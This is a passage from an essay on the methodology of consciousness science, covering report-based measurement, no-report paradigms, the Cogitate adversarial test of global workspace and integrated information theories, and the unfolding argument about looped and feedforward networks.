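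Gamez suggests several ways to separate a correlate from its surroundings, but they don't help here. One is to have people report the same experience in speech, in writing and in sign language, and look for the brain activity all three share, but in Rosseinsky's case every kind of report depends on the later area. Another is to compare seeing an object with imagining it. Suppose experience goes with both areas, the later one supplying outlines and the early one supplying detail, and imagination activates only the later one. The imagined lawn would be less detailed than the lawn she saw, but her reports would not show the difference. An experimenter who assumed reports were complete would wrongly conclude that the early area contributes nothing.

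Adopting the identity theory doesn't help here, just as it didn't with A and B, because identity theorists can disagree about which area's activity is the experience. Chalmers's bridging principle would exclude the early area, because that area's finer details are not available for controlling speech or action. But as Rosseinsky points out, this principle relies on functionalism, and Gamez wanted a method that did not depend on any such view.

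Kozuch and Kok (2026), in *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, propose matching the detail in experience to the detail that different brain areas represent. They argue that a neural system can be the basis of an experience only if the two have the same content. Suppose people experience colours in central vision in patches of 0.1 square degrees. (A fingernail at arm's length covers about one square degree.) A brain area that represents those colours in patches of 0.5 square degrees would be too coarse to be the basis of that experience, and one that represents them in patches of 0.05 square degrees would be too fine.

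Researchers using this method have to know how detailed the experience is, and they begin by asking people. Kozuch and Kok recognise that reports might be less detailed than experience. They consider this a serious worry when an experimenter flashes and masks an image, but less of one when people calmly judge the colours in front of them. That is a reasonable rule for everyday vision, where people can look again and correct themselves. But looking again would not help in Rosseinsky's case, because the early area's detail never reaches the systems that produce reports.

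### Sperling's letters

In real experiments, a well-timed question can sometimes bring out detail that people would otherwise not report. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, showed people cards of letters for a twentieth of a second. When a card had three rows of four letters, people could name only four or five letters, although they often said they had seen more.

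Sperling compared his solution to a school examination, which can test a whole course with a few questions if the students don't know them in advance. Just after the letters disappeared, a high, middle or low tone signalled which row the participant should report. She could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since she hadn't known which row it would be, about three quarters of every row must still have been available to her, or roughly nine of the twelve letters. The advantage faded as Sperling delayed the tone. According to Hanover College's online version of the experiment, the number of available letters fell to the usual span once the delay reached about 500 milliseconds.

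The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Consciousness, Accessibility, and the Mesh between Psychology and Neuroscience* (2007) that people in such experiments experience all or nearly all of the letters in detail, but can transfer only about four to the memory system they use for reports. Philosophers call this the overflow view because, on this view, experience contains more than a person can report. It explains why participants say they saw all the letters and why they do well whichever row the tone selects.

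Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett replied in *Consciousness Cannot Be Separated from Function* (2011). On their account, the brain briefly stores details of the letters unconsciously, and the tone brings one row into consciousness. Until then, the participant has only a general impression of an array of letters. This also explains the scores, and it implies that her claim to have seen all the letters is partly an illusion. Some later experiments fit this account well. When de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) placed letter-like shapes among the letters that participants did not have to report, participants often took the shapes for real letters.

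In another experiment, Sergent and colleagues (2013) used a cue to draw people's attention to the location of a faint striped patch after it had disappeared. Even when the cue came 400 milliseconds later, it made people more likely to say that they had seen the patch. This could mean that the cue turned an unconscious trace into an experience, but a defender of overflow can say that people had already experienced the patch and the cue kept them from forgetting it. The two sides disagree about whether people experienced the patch in the 400 milliseconds before the cue, when nobody was reporting anything.

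Sperling's result does not conflict with A4, because the participant could have reported any row if the tone had selected it. Gamez recommends a similar method, in which a brain is put into the same state repeatedly and asked a different question each time. A4 therefore allows the overflow view, at least for letters that people could have named. It also allows Cohen and Dennett's view, because under A4 all experiences are available for report, but something can be available for report without already being experienced.

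Cohen and Dennett also make a more general argument, using a thought experiment. Surgeons cut every connection between a patient's colour-processing area and the rest of his brain, but leave the area itself working normally. When he looks at a red apple, the area responds as it always did, but he says that he sees no colour. Someone might insist that he still has an experience of red, which he can't notice, remember or describe. Cohen and Dennett object that no experiment could test this claim, so a scientific theory should not include it.

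Cohen and Dennett are right that the claim that the patient experiences red is untestable, but so is the claim that he doesn't. Both are consistent with his words and with every recording of his brain. A functionalist will say there is nothing more to find out, because an experience that does nothing is not an experience, but that is a philosophical position, and the operation provides no evidence for it. Most people would probably side with Cohen and Dennett about this patient, because nothing he does suggests that he sees red. Sperling's participants, by contrast, say they saw all the letters, so the overflow view has some evidence in its favour.

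### Removing the report

Relying on reports can also make too much of the brain look important for experience. To press the right button, a participant has to notice what she sees, choose an answer, keep it in mind and move a finger. If some of these steps use the frontal cortex, it will be more active on "seen" trials even if it contributes nothing to seeing. This matters for the long-running dispute over whether the front of the brain is necessary for experience. Block (2019) considers that dispute a stand-in for a deeper one, over whether consciousness is a form of thinking or a form of perceiving.

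Researchers have therefore designed *no-report* experiments, in which they infer what a participant sees from something other than a deliberate response. Many use binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye receives a different image. People see the two images alternately, each for a few seconds, rather than a mixture, although nothing on the screen changes.

In *Binocular Rivalry: Frontal Activity Relates to Introspection and Action But Not to Perception* (2014), Frässle and colleagues showed one eye a grating moving left and the other a grating moving right. People's eyes slowly follow the motion they see and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus, so the direction of the slow movement indicates which grating a person sees. In the active condition, participants reported each switch in what they saw. In the passive condition, they only watched while the experimenters tracked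 their eyes. Both conditions included a replay, in which the gratings actually alternated on the screen. The researchers subtracted brain activity during replay from activity during rivalry to remove the activity that any visible change would produce.

A good deal of frontal activity remained in the active condition, as earlier studies had found. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (2023) reports that almost all of it disappeared in the passive condition. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal activity came from introspection and reporting, not from the perceptual switches.

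This is good evidence that studies using reports exaggerate the role of the frontal cortex, but it does not show that experience can occur without that region. People experience the gratings during both replay and rivalry, so if the frontal cortex contributed equally to both experiences, the subtraction would have cancelled its contribution. The method is better suited to finding out what makes perception switch than what experiencing a grating requires.

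fMRI may also have missed prefrontal activity that occurs without reports. Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, warned against excluding relevant evidence. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, note that recordings from single cells in monkeys have shown clear prefrontal activity without reports, where fMRI and scalp electrodes did not readily detect it. *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception* (2023) found some evidence in people too, using scalp electrodes and an image that people see sometimes as one object and sometimes as two. Signals from the front of the head to the back reflected the single-object view even when participants reported nothing.

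Even if the frontal cortex responds during passive viewing, its activity may have more to do with thought than with perception. A participant with nothing to do may silently name what she sees or wonder when the image will change. Block raised this difficulty, known as the "bored monkey problem", and Cohen and colleagues (2024) call it an inherent limitation of no-report experiments. Giving participants a different task leaves them less time for such thoughts but cannot rule them out.

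### Checking the substitute against reports

Inferring what someone sees from an eye movement requires a bridging assumption, just as inferring it from a button press does. *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022) recounts that Frässle and colleagues confirmed that the reflex agreed with participants' reports before they used it without reports. Naber, Frässle and Einhäuser had earlier made a similar comparison in *Perceptual Rivalry* (2011). They showed ten people a red and a green grating, varied the brightness of the green one, and asked them to report which they saw by pressing a button. When each eye received a different grating, participants' pupils were smaller while they saw the brighter one, although the light reaching their eyes stayed the same. Once researchers have established such a relation, they can infer what people see without asking.

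This check, or calibration, has to use reports because nobody can compare an eye movement with an experience directly. The substitute therefore has the same limitations as reports. If people regularly had experiences they could not report, a researcher relying on the calibration would classify those moments as unseen. Rosseinsky's participant could report only a rough green surface, so an eye movement chosen to match her reports would not show whether she had also experienced the blades of grass.

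Researchers also have to assume that the relation holds once the reports stop. Brascamp and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability* (2021). They found that the pupil's response when perception switches has two parts, a constriction that accompanies the change in perception and a dilation that accompanies carrying out a task. A researcher who calibrated pupil size while people were pressing buttons, without separating the two parts, would partly be measuring the task she wanted to remove.

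Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, did the calibration on a larger scale. They showed participants faces so faint that participants reported seeing only about half of them. Participants had to report faces in some positions on the screen and could ignore the rest. When people reported seeing a face, their pupils widened, they blinked more and their eyes made fewer tiny involuntary jumps. The researchers trained a computer program to recognize this pattern, then used it to infer which of the ignored faces people had seen.

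Brain scans of 65 participants then showed early activity in several frontal areas for the seen faces, whether or not people had to report them. Later frontal activity was much stronger and longer-lasting when people had to report the faces. This suggests that reporting accounts for some, but not all, of the frontal activity in earlier experiments.

Kronemer and colleagues also applied the program to the gaps between faces, when the screen showed no face. It still classified some moments as "perceived", and many of the same brain areas became more active at those moments, though the activity was weaker in areas that detect visual objects. The researchers suggest that participants may have been conscious of something else. Alternatively, the program may have been partly detecting changes in alertness. Finding out would have required asking the participants what they were experiencing. According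 to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the characteristic defect of no-report designs is that researchers do not know what the participant experienced.

A supporter of GNWT can use the same gap to explain Frässle's result. She can accept that the reflex tracks experience while people attend to the gratings and report them, but doubt that it still does when they watch idly. She might say that if the frontal broadcast stops, the experience stops or fades along with it, and only the reflex continues. This is hard to believe, since people who watch a moving pattern without describing it don't usually think it has vanished. But they judge whether it has vanished by noticing the pattern or remembering it afterwards, and the supporter can reply that the broadcast occurs at exactly those moments.

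### Recordings from inside the brain

Some recent studies avoid the limitations of scanners by recording from electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*, tested 29 people in three experiments using faint faces. Participants pressed a button as soon as they saw a face, answered after a delay, or only watched. The researchers trained a program to tell seen faces from unseen ones using recordings from the immediate-response task. It also worked on recordings from the delayed-response task in every brain region they examined.

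Participants gave no answers during passive viewing, so the researchers showed faces at two intensities and assumed that people would see the stronger ones more often. The program could still distinguish the two intensities from signals in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain toward the back, but not from signals in the parietal or frontal cortex. Activity in the ventral visual cortex is therefore not just a by-product of reporting. But a signal that followed the physical strength of the image, whatever the person experienced, would also have differed between the two intensities. In their 2026 review, Stockart and colleagues say that such comparisons need to be interpreted together with results from people who do report.

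The negative result for the frontal cortex is also hard to interpret. Doctors place the electrodes where a patient's treatment requires them, so a study can easily miss a small group of relevant cells. In the large study of GNWT and IIT, the Cogitate Consortium could distinguish faces from objects using prefrontal signals even when the images were irrelevant to the task, though only for a few tenths of a second. Stockart and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of this kind and report that researchers still disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex is among the neural correlates of consciousness.

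An earlier study shows how much depends on reports even when the recordings are excellent. Six patients looked at barely visible pictures. They reported seeing a picture more often if the experimenters made it clearer, and also if they had already seen a clear version of it. At six of seven recording sites in the visual cortex, activity increased when the picture was clearer, but at none of them did it increase when the patient had seen the picture before. These recordings fit two interpretations of the reports. If prior exposure changes what people experience, activity at these sites is not a correlate of the experience and may only lead up to it. But if prior exposure only makes people more willing to say that they saw something, the activity could be a correlate after all.

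Fahrenfort and colleagues discuss a related problem in *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'* (2025). Each participant has a criterion, which is how strong an impression must be before they call it "seen". A cautious participant may call faint experiences "not seen", and the experimenter will then mistake the accompanying brain activity for unconscious processing. Researchers can correct for some of this error by varying instructions and rewards and measuring how far people's criteria shift, but they have to assume that these changes affect only people's answers and not their experiences.

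### What these experiments show if closure holds

Some of these results require no assumption about experience. Rivalry produces more frontal activity when people have to report it, and activity in the ventral visual cortex distinguishes strong images from weak ones even when people don't have to report anything. These facts about the brain can refute a theory's physical claims, such as a claim that frontal activity during rivalry is the same with or without a task.

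Any conclusion about experience needs A3 or something close to it. If reports did not vary with experience at all, researchers could learn nothing about experience by sorting recordings into "seen" and "not seen", or by using an eye movement they had checked against those reports. Few people doubt A3 in this weak form. It supports the modest conclusion that brain activity that consistently differs between seen and unseen trials is connected with experience in some way, as a correlate, a precondition or a consequence.

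Without A4, a researcher cannot infer that people who report nothing experienced nothing, because participants in a masking experiment may have experienced some of the faces they did not report. Theory A implies 40 such unreported experiences, which A4 rules out. A researcher who assumes A4 has therefore rejected theory A before the first trial, and closure gives her no reason to reject it.

A6 helps exclude brain activity that merely accompanies a report or follows it. Removing the report also helps, because it eliminates much of the activity involved in answering. But every step from the retina to the finger helps cause the report, so A6 can't show at which step experience occurs. In Rosseinsky's case, the early area causes the report by way of the later one, and both would remain active if the participant looked at the lawn without reporting anything. A researcher who concludes that the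 participant did not experience the separate blades of grass is relying on A4.

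## Preregistered contests between rival theories

The task, recording method and assumptions that researchers choose before collecting data can favour a theory. In *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, Yaron and colleagues (2022) compiled 412 experiments from 2001 to 2019 whose results had been interpreted in light of GNWT, IIT, higher-order theories or recurrent processing theory. They found that an experiment's methods alone were enough to predict which theory its results would support.

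Most of the experimenters had also interpreted their results after the fact instead of testing a critical prediction. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* concludes from this that experiments should question theories, not just try to support them. In *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the database, Cleeremans notes that work on each of the four theories barely engaged with work on the others. Liad Mudrik, who helped build the database, told Medical Xpress (2022) that the findings taken together implicate almost the entire brain, which fits none of the theories.

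Part of this pattern may be harmless, because supporters of different theories often study different questions. Two laboratories can also both record the brain's activity correctly and still support opposite theories if their methods contain different bridging assumptions. For example, a laboratory that asks participants for a report on every trial tends to find more frontal activity than one that doesn't.

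### How an adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, proponents of rival theories agree in advance on conflicting predictions and on what each result would mean. Neutral laboratories then run the experiment. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is funding a series of such projects on consciousness, and the first was the Cogitate Consortium's contest between GNWT and IIT.

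Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) describe the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. It included two experiments and involved six laboratories with no stake in either theory. The consortium preregistered the first experiment, recording the predictions, analyses and criteria for passing or failing beforehand. A result could support a theory, refute it or "challenge" it, which meant that the result counted against the theory but was inconclusive because of the limits of current methods.

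The theories' proponents helped design the experiment but did not collect or analyse the data. For two of the three recording methods, the researchers developed their analyses on a third of the data, then ran them unchanged on the rest. They could not do this with recordings from electrodes inside the brain, because few patients have such electrodes.

### The Cogitate experiment

The consortium published its results in 2025 in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. It had tested 256 people in three groups. The researchers scanned 120 with fMRI and used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to measure the magnetic fields produced by the brains of another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes.

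Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters or meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, in the centre of a screen. Each category had 20 items, which appeared facing forward, left or right, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. At the start of a block, participants learned two targets, such as one particular face and one particular object, and had to press a button when either appeared. In that block, all faces and objects were relevant to the task, while letters and letter-like shapes were not. In other blocks, only the letters and letter-like shapes were relevant. The researchers could therefore look for brain activity that accompanied a kind of picture whether or not people needed to attend to it.

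Unlike a masking experiment, this one had no "unseen" trials. The consortium assumed that participants experienced every picture, which it had checked with a surprise memory test in the separate control experiment. It then tested whether the brain activity each camp had predicted was also present. If someone has an experience without a certain kind of brain activity, that activity cannot be necessary for the experience.

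| Question | Prediction for GNWT | Prediction for IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the picture? | The prefrontal cortex must be among them | Areas at the back of the cortex carry the most, and prefrontal signals add nothing |
| How long does the activity last? | A prefrontal burst 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears, and another after it disappears | As long as the picture is visible, at the back of the cortex |
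| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal areas with areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Early visual areas with areas specialised for faces or objects, as long as the picture is visible |

### Where the brain carries information about a picture

To find out what information a brain region carried, the researchers trained a program to tell recordings made while participants viewed faces from recordings made while they viewed objects. They trained it on blocks where those pictures were irrelevant to the task and tested it on blocks where they were relevant. Chance accuracy was 50 percent. The program was more than 95 percent accurate with data from electrodes at the back of the brain, for roughly as long as the picture was visible. With data from prefrontal electrodes, it was about 70 percent accurate, and only briefly.

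The program could also tell which way a face was turned, but only from signals at the back of the brain. The researchers found no sign of this information in recordings from the prefrontal electrodes, and a statistical comparison favoured its absence by a factor of between 5 and 9. With MEG, the program was right 35 percent of the time using prefrontal signals, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and even that signal may have leaked from visual areas. The researchers also found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a participant was looking at. Adding prefrontal signals to those from the back of the brain did not make the program more accurate. Supporters of IIT expected this, but it also fits GNWT, whose supporters think the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding any.

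These are all physical findings. The missing information about orientation counts against GNWT only if we also assume that participants experienced the orientation. Stanislas Dehaene, who replied for GNWT when the results appeared, was unsure that they were ever aware of it, because it never mattered to their task. His doubt seems surprising, since it is hard to imagine seeing a face without seeing which way it is turned.

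Dehaene also argued that the methods could have missed the information. He thinks prefrontal cells tuned to different features lie close together, so an electrode that pools tens of thousands of them would blur their signals. In a lecture, Dehaene (2026) pointed to recordings of single prefrontal neurons that signalled which image an animal perceived, even though the animal did not have to respond. Further recordings could show whether such neurons also carry information about orientation, but they would not show whether people experience an orientation they have no reason to notice.

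IIT's supporters face a similar problem, because good decoding from the back of the brain does not show that experience is there. Dehaene noted that visual neurons still respond selectively under general anaesthesia, and GNWT's supporters attribute such responses to unconscious processing. IIT's proponents had not considered the decoding prediction critical, since their theory concerns how the brain's parts influence one another rather than what an outside observer can learn from them.

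Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who replied for IIT, didn't see the prefrontal information about faces and objects as much of a problem for the theory either. They suggested that some prefrontal areas might contribute an abstract or evaluative aspect of seeing a face, but maintained that people would still experience faces if the prefrontal cortex were inactive.

### How long the activity lasts

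GNWT's supporters had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern, though many responded when the picture appeared. A less restrictive analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both times, but earlier than predicted. The consortium regards the missing second burst as the most substantial challenge to GNWT. Poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain it, because the same analysis found both bursts at ten electrodes in visual areas.

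At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. Of the 53 that responded more strongly to faces, only 8 stayed active that long. Together, though, the electrodes there carried information for the full 1.5 seconds about whether the picture was a face or an object. Information about which way a face was turned faded after about half a second. The MEG data supported neither theory. IIT still passed under the agreed criteria, which required lasting information about only one feature of the picture.

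Both camps can accept all of these measurements. They become evidence about the theories only if we assume that participants experienced each picture for as long as it was on the screen. According to Chis-Ciure, all parties had agreed on this assumption beforehand. Dehaene questioned it after seeing the results. He suggested that participants briefly became aware of each picture and then thought about something else, which would match the short prefrontal burst. They may also never have consciously noticed the picture disappear, which was irrelevant to them.

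Supporters of IIT think that a participant who was shown a picture for 1.5 seconds experienced it the whole time, as the lasting activity at the back of her brain suggests. Dehaene thinks that she experienced it briefly and that the later activity in her visual areas was unconscious. The two accounts disagree about her experience, as theories A and B do in the 100-trial experiment, but the recordings are the same on either account.

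Dehaene's suggestion is plausible, since the MEG participants had to watch well over a thousand pictures. But he made it after a failed prediction, so we should trust it less. The memory test doesn't settle whether he is right, because someone can remember a picture after experiencing it for only a moment.

Dehaene proposed asking participants how long they kept the picture in mind. This would help in an argument with someone who trusts such answers, but supporters of IIT could say that people continue to experience a picture after they stop thinking about it. He also proposed making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having an object move behind a screen. If a second prefrontal burst then appeared, we would learn that the burst depends on attention, but not whether people experience a disappearance they ignore.

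The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's current impasse to the wider assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, it may also be a mistake to look for brain activity that starts and stops with the experience of each picture.

### Which areas synchronise

Electrical activity in the brain rises and falls in waves. Two areas are synchronised if their waves keep a constant relation, for example if one always peaks slightly before the other. The researchers measured this with pairwise phase consistency (PPC). For each trial j, let θⱼ be the difference in phase between the two areas at a given time and frequency. With N trials,

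PPC = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × the sum of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials j and k

There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so this is the average cosine. If the phase difference is the same on every trial, every cosine is 1, so the average is 1. If it varies at random, positive and negative cosines cancel out and the average is close to 0.

Neither theory passed. The implanted electrodes showed some synchrony between early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects, but only at low frequencies and for less than 0.75 seconds. Most of it arose because both areas were responding to the same picture. The electrodes showed no synchrony of the predicted kind with the prefrontal cortex.

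The consortium considers this the most direct challenge to IIT. Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the results did not support the prediction but thought the test was weak, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This complaint is reasonable, and the consortium acknowledged the problem. The three also objected to the researchers relaxing a preregistered rule that limited the analysis to electrodes with sustained activity. This matters less, because the researchers got similar results when they restricted the analysis to active electrodes.

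IIT's proponents also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had expected. Chis-Ciure notes that the final pass criteria did not restrict the frequency, although the published article says the prediction was about high-frequency gamma waves. The preregistration's summary of the prediction also included the pictures shown for the shortest time, but its detailed analysis plans left them out. These inconsistencies gave the two sides more room to argue about what the result meant.

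After PPC detected so little, the researchers tried a measure based on the strength of the waves instead of their timing. With this measure, the implanted electrodes showed a connection between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces and objects, at about the time GNWT's supporters had predicted. The connection with early visual areas was again brief. These results are weaker evidence than preregistered ones because the researchers chose the measure after the first one had failed.

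IIT's proponents predicted that certain brain areas synchronise while a picture is visible. They derived this in two steps. First, seeing a face with its contours in a particular place requires causal relations among the nerve cells that contribute those features. Second, those relations should probably produce synchrony. If the measurements are good enough, they count against the second step. IIT's supporters can keep the first step, which links experience to causal relations, and look for some other sign of those relations.

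### What failed predictions show about experience

The closure argument does not protect a theory from false claims about the brain, such as the prediction of a second prefrontal burst. The consortium noted that some of these failed predictions count against more than one theory. For example, the missing prefrontal information challenges higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience.

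The closure argument does challenge using such failures to infer where experience occurs. Suppose GNWT's supporters say that the prefrontal cortex responds only to changes people attend to, and IIT's supporters say that causal relations in visual areas need not produce gamma synchrony. If both revisions are true, both camps can accept the same account of the recordings. The experiment then gives no further reason to place the experience in one area instead of the other, unless we add an assumption about what participants experienced and for how long.

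Chis-Ciure's rule, that a success supports a claim only if a failure would have counted against it, has a counterpart in probability theory. Let E be a successful result, and suppose it has a probability of 0.8 if a theory is true and 0.5 if its rival is true. Then failure has a probability of 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.5 if the rival is. In general,

if P(E | theory) > P(E | rival), then P(not E | theory) < P(not E | rival)

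If two theories agree about everything physical, any experimental result is equally probable under both, so no result can favor one over the other.

Chis-Ciure thinks that researchers often ignore the rule when they interpret results. They credit a success to the whole theory but blame a failure on the electrodes or the choice of frequency. He gives Dehaene's reply as an example. Dehaene pointed out that the experiment had tested none of IIT's mathematics. It had not tested the core of the workspace account either, but he treated the prefrontal burst as confirmation of that account.

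Chis-Ciure proposes recording in advance which part of a theory each result would count for or against. A theory revised after a failure would count as a new version, and the revised part would have no direct support until researchers had tested it on new data. This would have made the dispute over frequencies easier to settle. For the dispute over how long participants experienced a picture, both camps would also have to commit to a bridging assumption and keep to it after seeing the results. Even then, they would have shown only what follows from that assumption. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* likewise concludes that the experiment's more important lesson is about measurement.

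### The dispute over whether IIT is scientific

In September 2023, before the consortium published its full results, more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reproduces part of it. The signatories wanted the label to apply until "the theory as a whole" is testable, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share. They were particularly concerned that, on some interpretations of IIT, even plants may be conscious. They also complained that the Cogitate experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental aspects (New York Times, 2025).

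Some of the signatories developed the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. ICREA (2025), a Catalan research institution, summarises their article as an argument that IIT is not testable. One of their reasons is that the theory defines an exact quantity of integrated information, called phi, but experimenters use substitutes that measure something else. Results from these substitutes therefore don't establish the theory's central claims.

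Tononi and his colleagues answered in the same journal that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) critically assessed the charge and tried to draw constructive lessons from the dispute. Mudrik had already argued that IIT is testable at the level of the brain because the Cogitate experiment had falsified one of its predictions.

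Mudrik and the critics are talking about different parts of IIT. The consortium tested the theory's prediction about synchrony, which failed, but not its claim that experience is a cause-effect structure. However, the consortium said that the central claims of both theories are difficult to test directly. If an untested central claim makes IIT unscientific, the same standard applies to the claim that information becomes conscious when a workspace broadcasts it. The problem extends to any set of theories that obey closure by Kleiner and Hartmann's definition.

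The critics have a better case when they object to IIT's supporters extending the theory as far as plants. With people, researchers can start from reports, but they have no comparable starting point for plants. For the same reason, no experiment can show that plants are *not* conscious. Most people think it much more likely that they aren't, but that judgement rests on background beliefs about which things have experiences. A separate objection to IIT, the unfolding argument, concerns systems with different internal wiring and the same outputs.

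### Contests since Cogitate

The Cogitate Consortium's second experiment will compare conscious with unconscious perception, which Dehaene considered the main thing missing from the first. According to McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness*, a second large study is under way. The consortium has released its recordings, including those described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so other researchers can check the analyses. Researchers will need a measure of consciousness to sort the new trials into conscious and unconscious ones, so they will again face the difficulties with reports.

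*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned contest between the same two theories in monkeys and mice. It has no results yet. Animal experiments let researchers record from single cells and interfere with brain areas, which could answer Dehaene's complaint that the first contest was purely correlational. However, researchers have to infer an animal's experience from its behaviour.

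If a monkey stops responding to faces when researchers silence its prefrontal cortex, the two camps can disagree about whether it has lost the experience or only the response, as with the magnetic pulse in the 100-trial experiment. GNWT's supporters would find it harder to explain why a monkey continued to respond flexibly to faces. They would have to say that another area had taken over the broadcast or that the monkey was responding unconsciously. A physical claim about what the prefrontal cortex is needed for would then have failed, whatever the monkey experienced.

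*Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports on a paper in *Neuron* in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, a past president and the president-elect of the field's main scientific association, argue that large theories of consciousness have not been useful enough to justify the attention they receive.

Others have used the adversarial format without an experiment. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes how Kelvin McQueen defended the collapse proposal he had developed with Chalmers, which draws on IIT, against a critic, Müller, who questioned whether it could still be tested in practice. With a neutral mediator, they worked through a minimal case and found that the equations need a surprisingly large number of extra terms for different kinds of experience to affect collapse differently.

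## Systems that give the same reports with different inner workings

The contests between GNWT and IIT tested both theories on human brains. But IIT also implies that two systems can behave alike and yet differ in whether they are conscious, because they are wired differently. Some critics think this is enough to reject IIT without any experiment. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Unfolding Argument* that for every system IIT counts as conscious, there could be another that gives the same reports but that IIT counts as unconscious.

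Their objection concerns what they call causal structure theories, according to which consciousness depends on how a system's parts influence one another. IIT and recurrent processing theory are two examples. Supporters of both think consciousness requires loops, in which signals return to parts they have already passed through. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output. Its integrated information, phi, is therefore zero, and according to IIT it has no experience.

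### A network with a loop and a network without one

Suppose a network receives three bits, one after another, and has to output their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Two units joined in a loop can do this. The first unit takes the value 1 if either the incoming bit or the second unit is 1, but not both. The second unit copies the first. If a bit arrives on every other time step, the copy is ready when the next bit arrives, and after each bit the first unit holds the parity of all the bits received so far. For the input 1, 0, 1, it holds 1, then 1, then 0.

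A feedforward network can do the same job. Delay units hold back the first two bits until the third arrives. One gate compares the first bit with the second, and another gate compares the result with the third. For 1, 0, 1, the first gate gives 1 and the second gives 0. The two networks give the same answer for all eight possible inputs, so someone who could only send in bits and read the answers could not tell which network she had. According to IIT, the looped network has a phi above zero, because each of its units affects the other, and the feedforward network has a phi of zero.

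The two networks are equivalent only for three bits. If a fourth bit arrived, the looped network could process it without changes, while the feedforward one would need another gate and more delay units. Feedforward networks often need many more units than looped ones for the same task. But mathematicians have proved that, with enough units, networks of either kind can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Doerig and colleagues call replacing a looped network with a feedforward one "unfolding".

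They build their argument on four premises:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, based on people's reports.
2. For any looped system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't treat internal workings as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out which internal workings go with consciousness.

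If supporters of IIT accept that the unfolded system is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, they have no evidence for the denial except the theory itself, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that this position is outside empirical science.

In one of their examples, a surgeon replaces the looped circuits that process sound in a woman's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve signals as the old circuits, so the rest of her brain works as before. She still says that the rain sounds like music. But according to IIT, her experience of sound has changed or disappeared. Stimulating her brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses would not show whether it has, because the stimulation is another input, and the implant can reproduce the old circuits' response to that too.

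The replacement also works in the other direction. An engineer could add a looped device that scrambles the signals in a feedforward network, followed by a feedforward part that unscrambles them. The outputs would stay the same, but she could make phi as high as she liked. With the right device, the network would report seeing a cat even though IIT implied it was smelling ham.

Doerig and colleagues do not deny that phi may be a useful guide to whether a patient is awake. They suggest that human brains have loops because a feedforward brain with the same abilities would not fit inside a skull. Phi could then rise and fall with consciousness in humans without being consciousness itself.

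### Two tollbooths with three bits each

A defender of IIT might answer that an unfolded system isn't a fair comparison because it is so much larger. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, removed this difference by designing two circuits of the same size. Each controls an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. To count the coins, each circuit needs eight internal states, stored in three bits. The circuits differ in which pattern of bits stands for which count.

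| Coins since the barrier last lifted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with feedback | 000 | 110 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 100 |
| Circuit without feedback | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |

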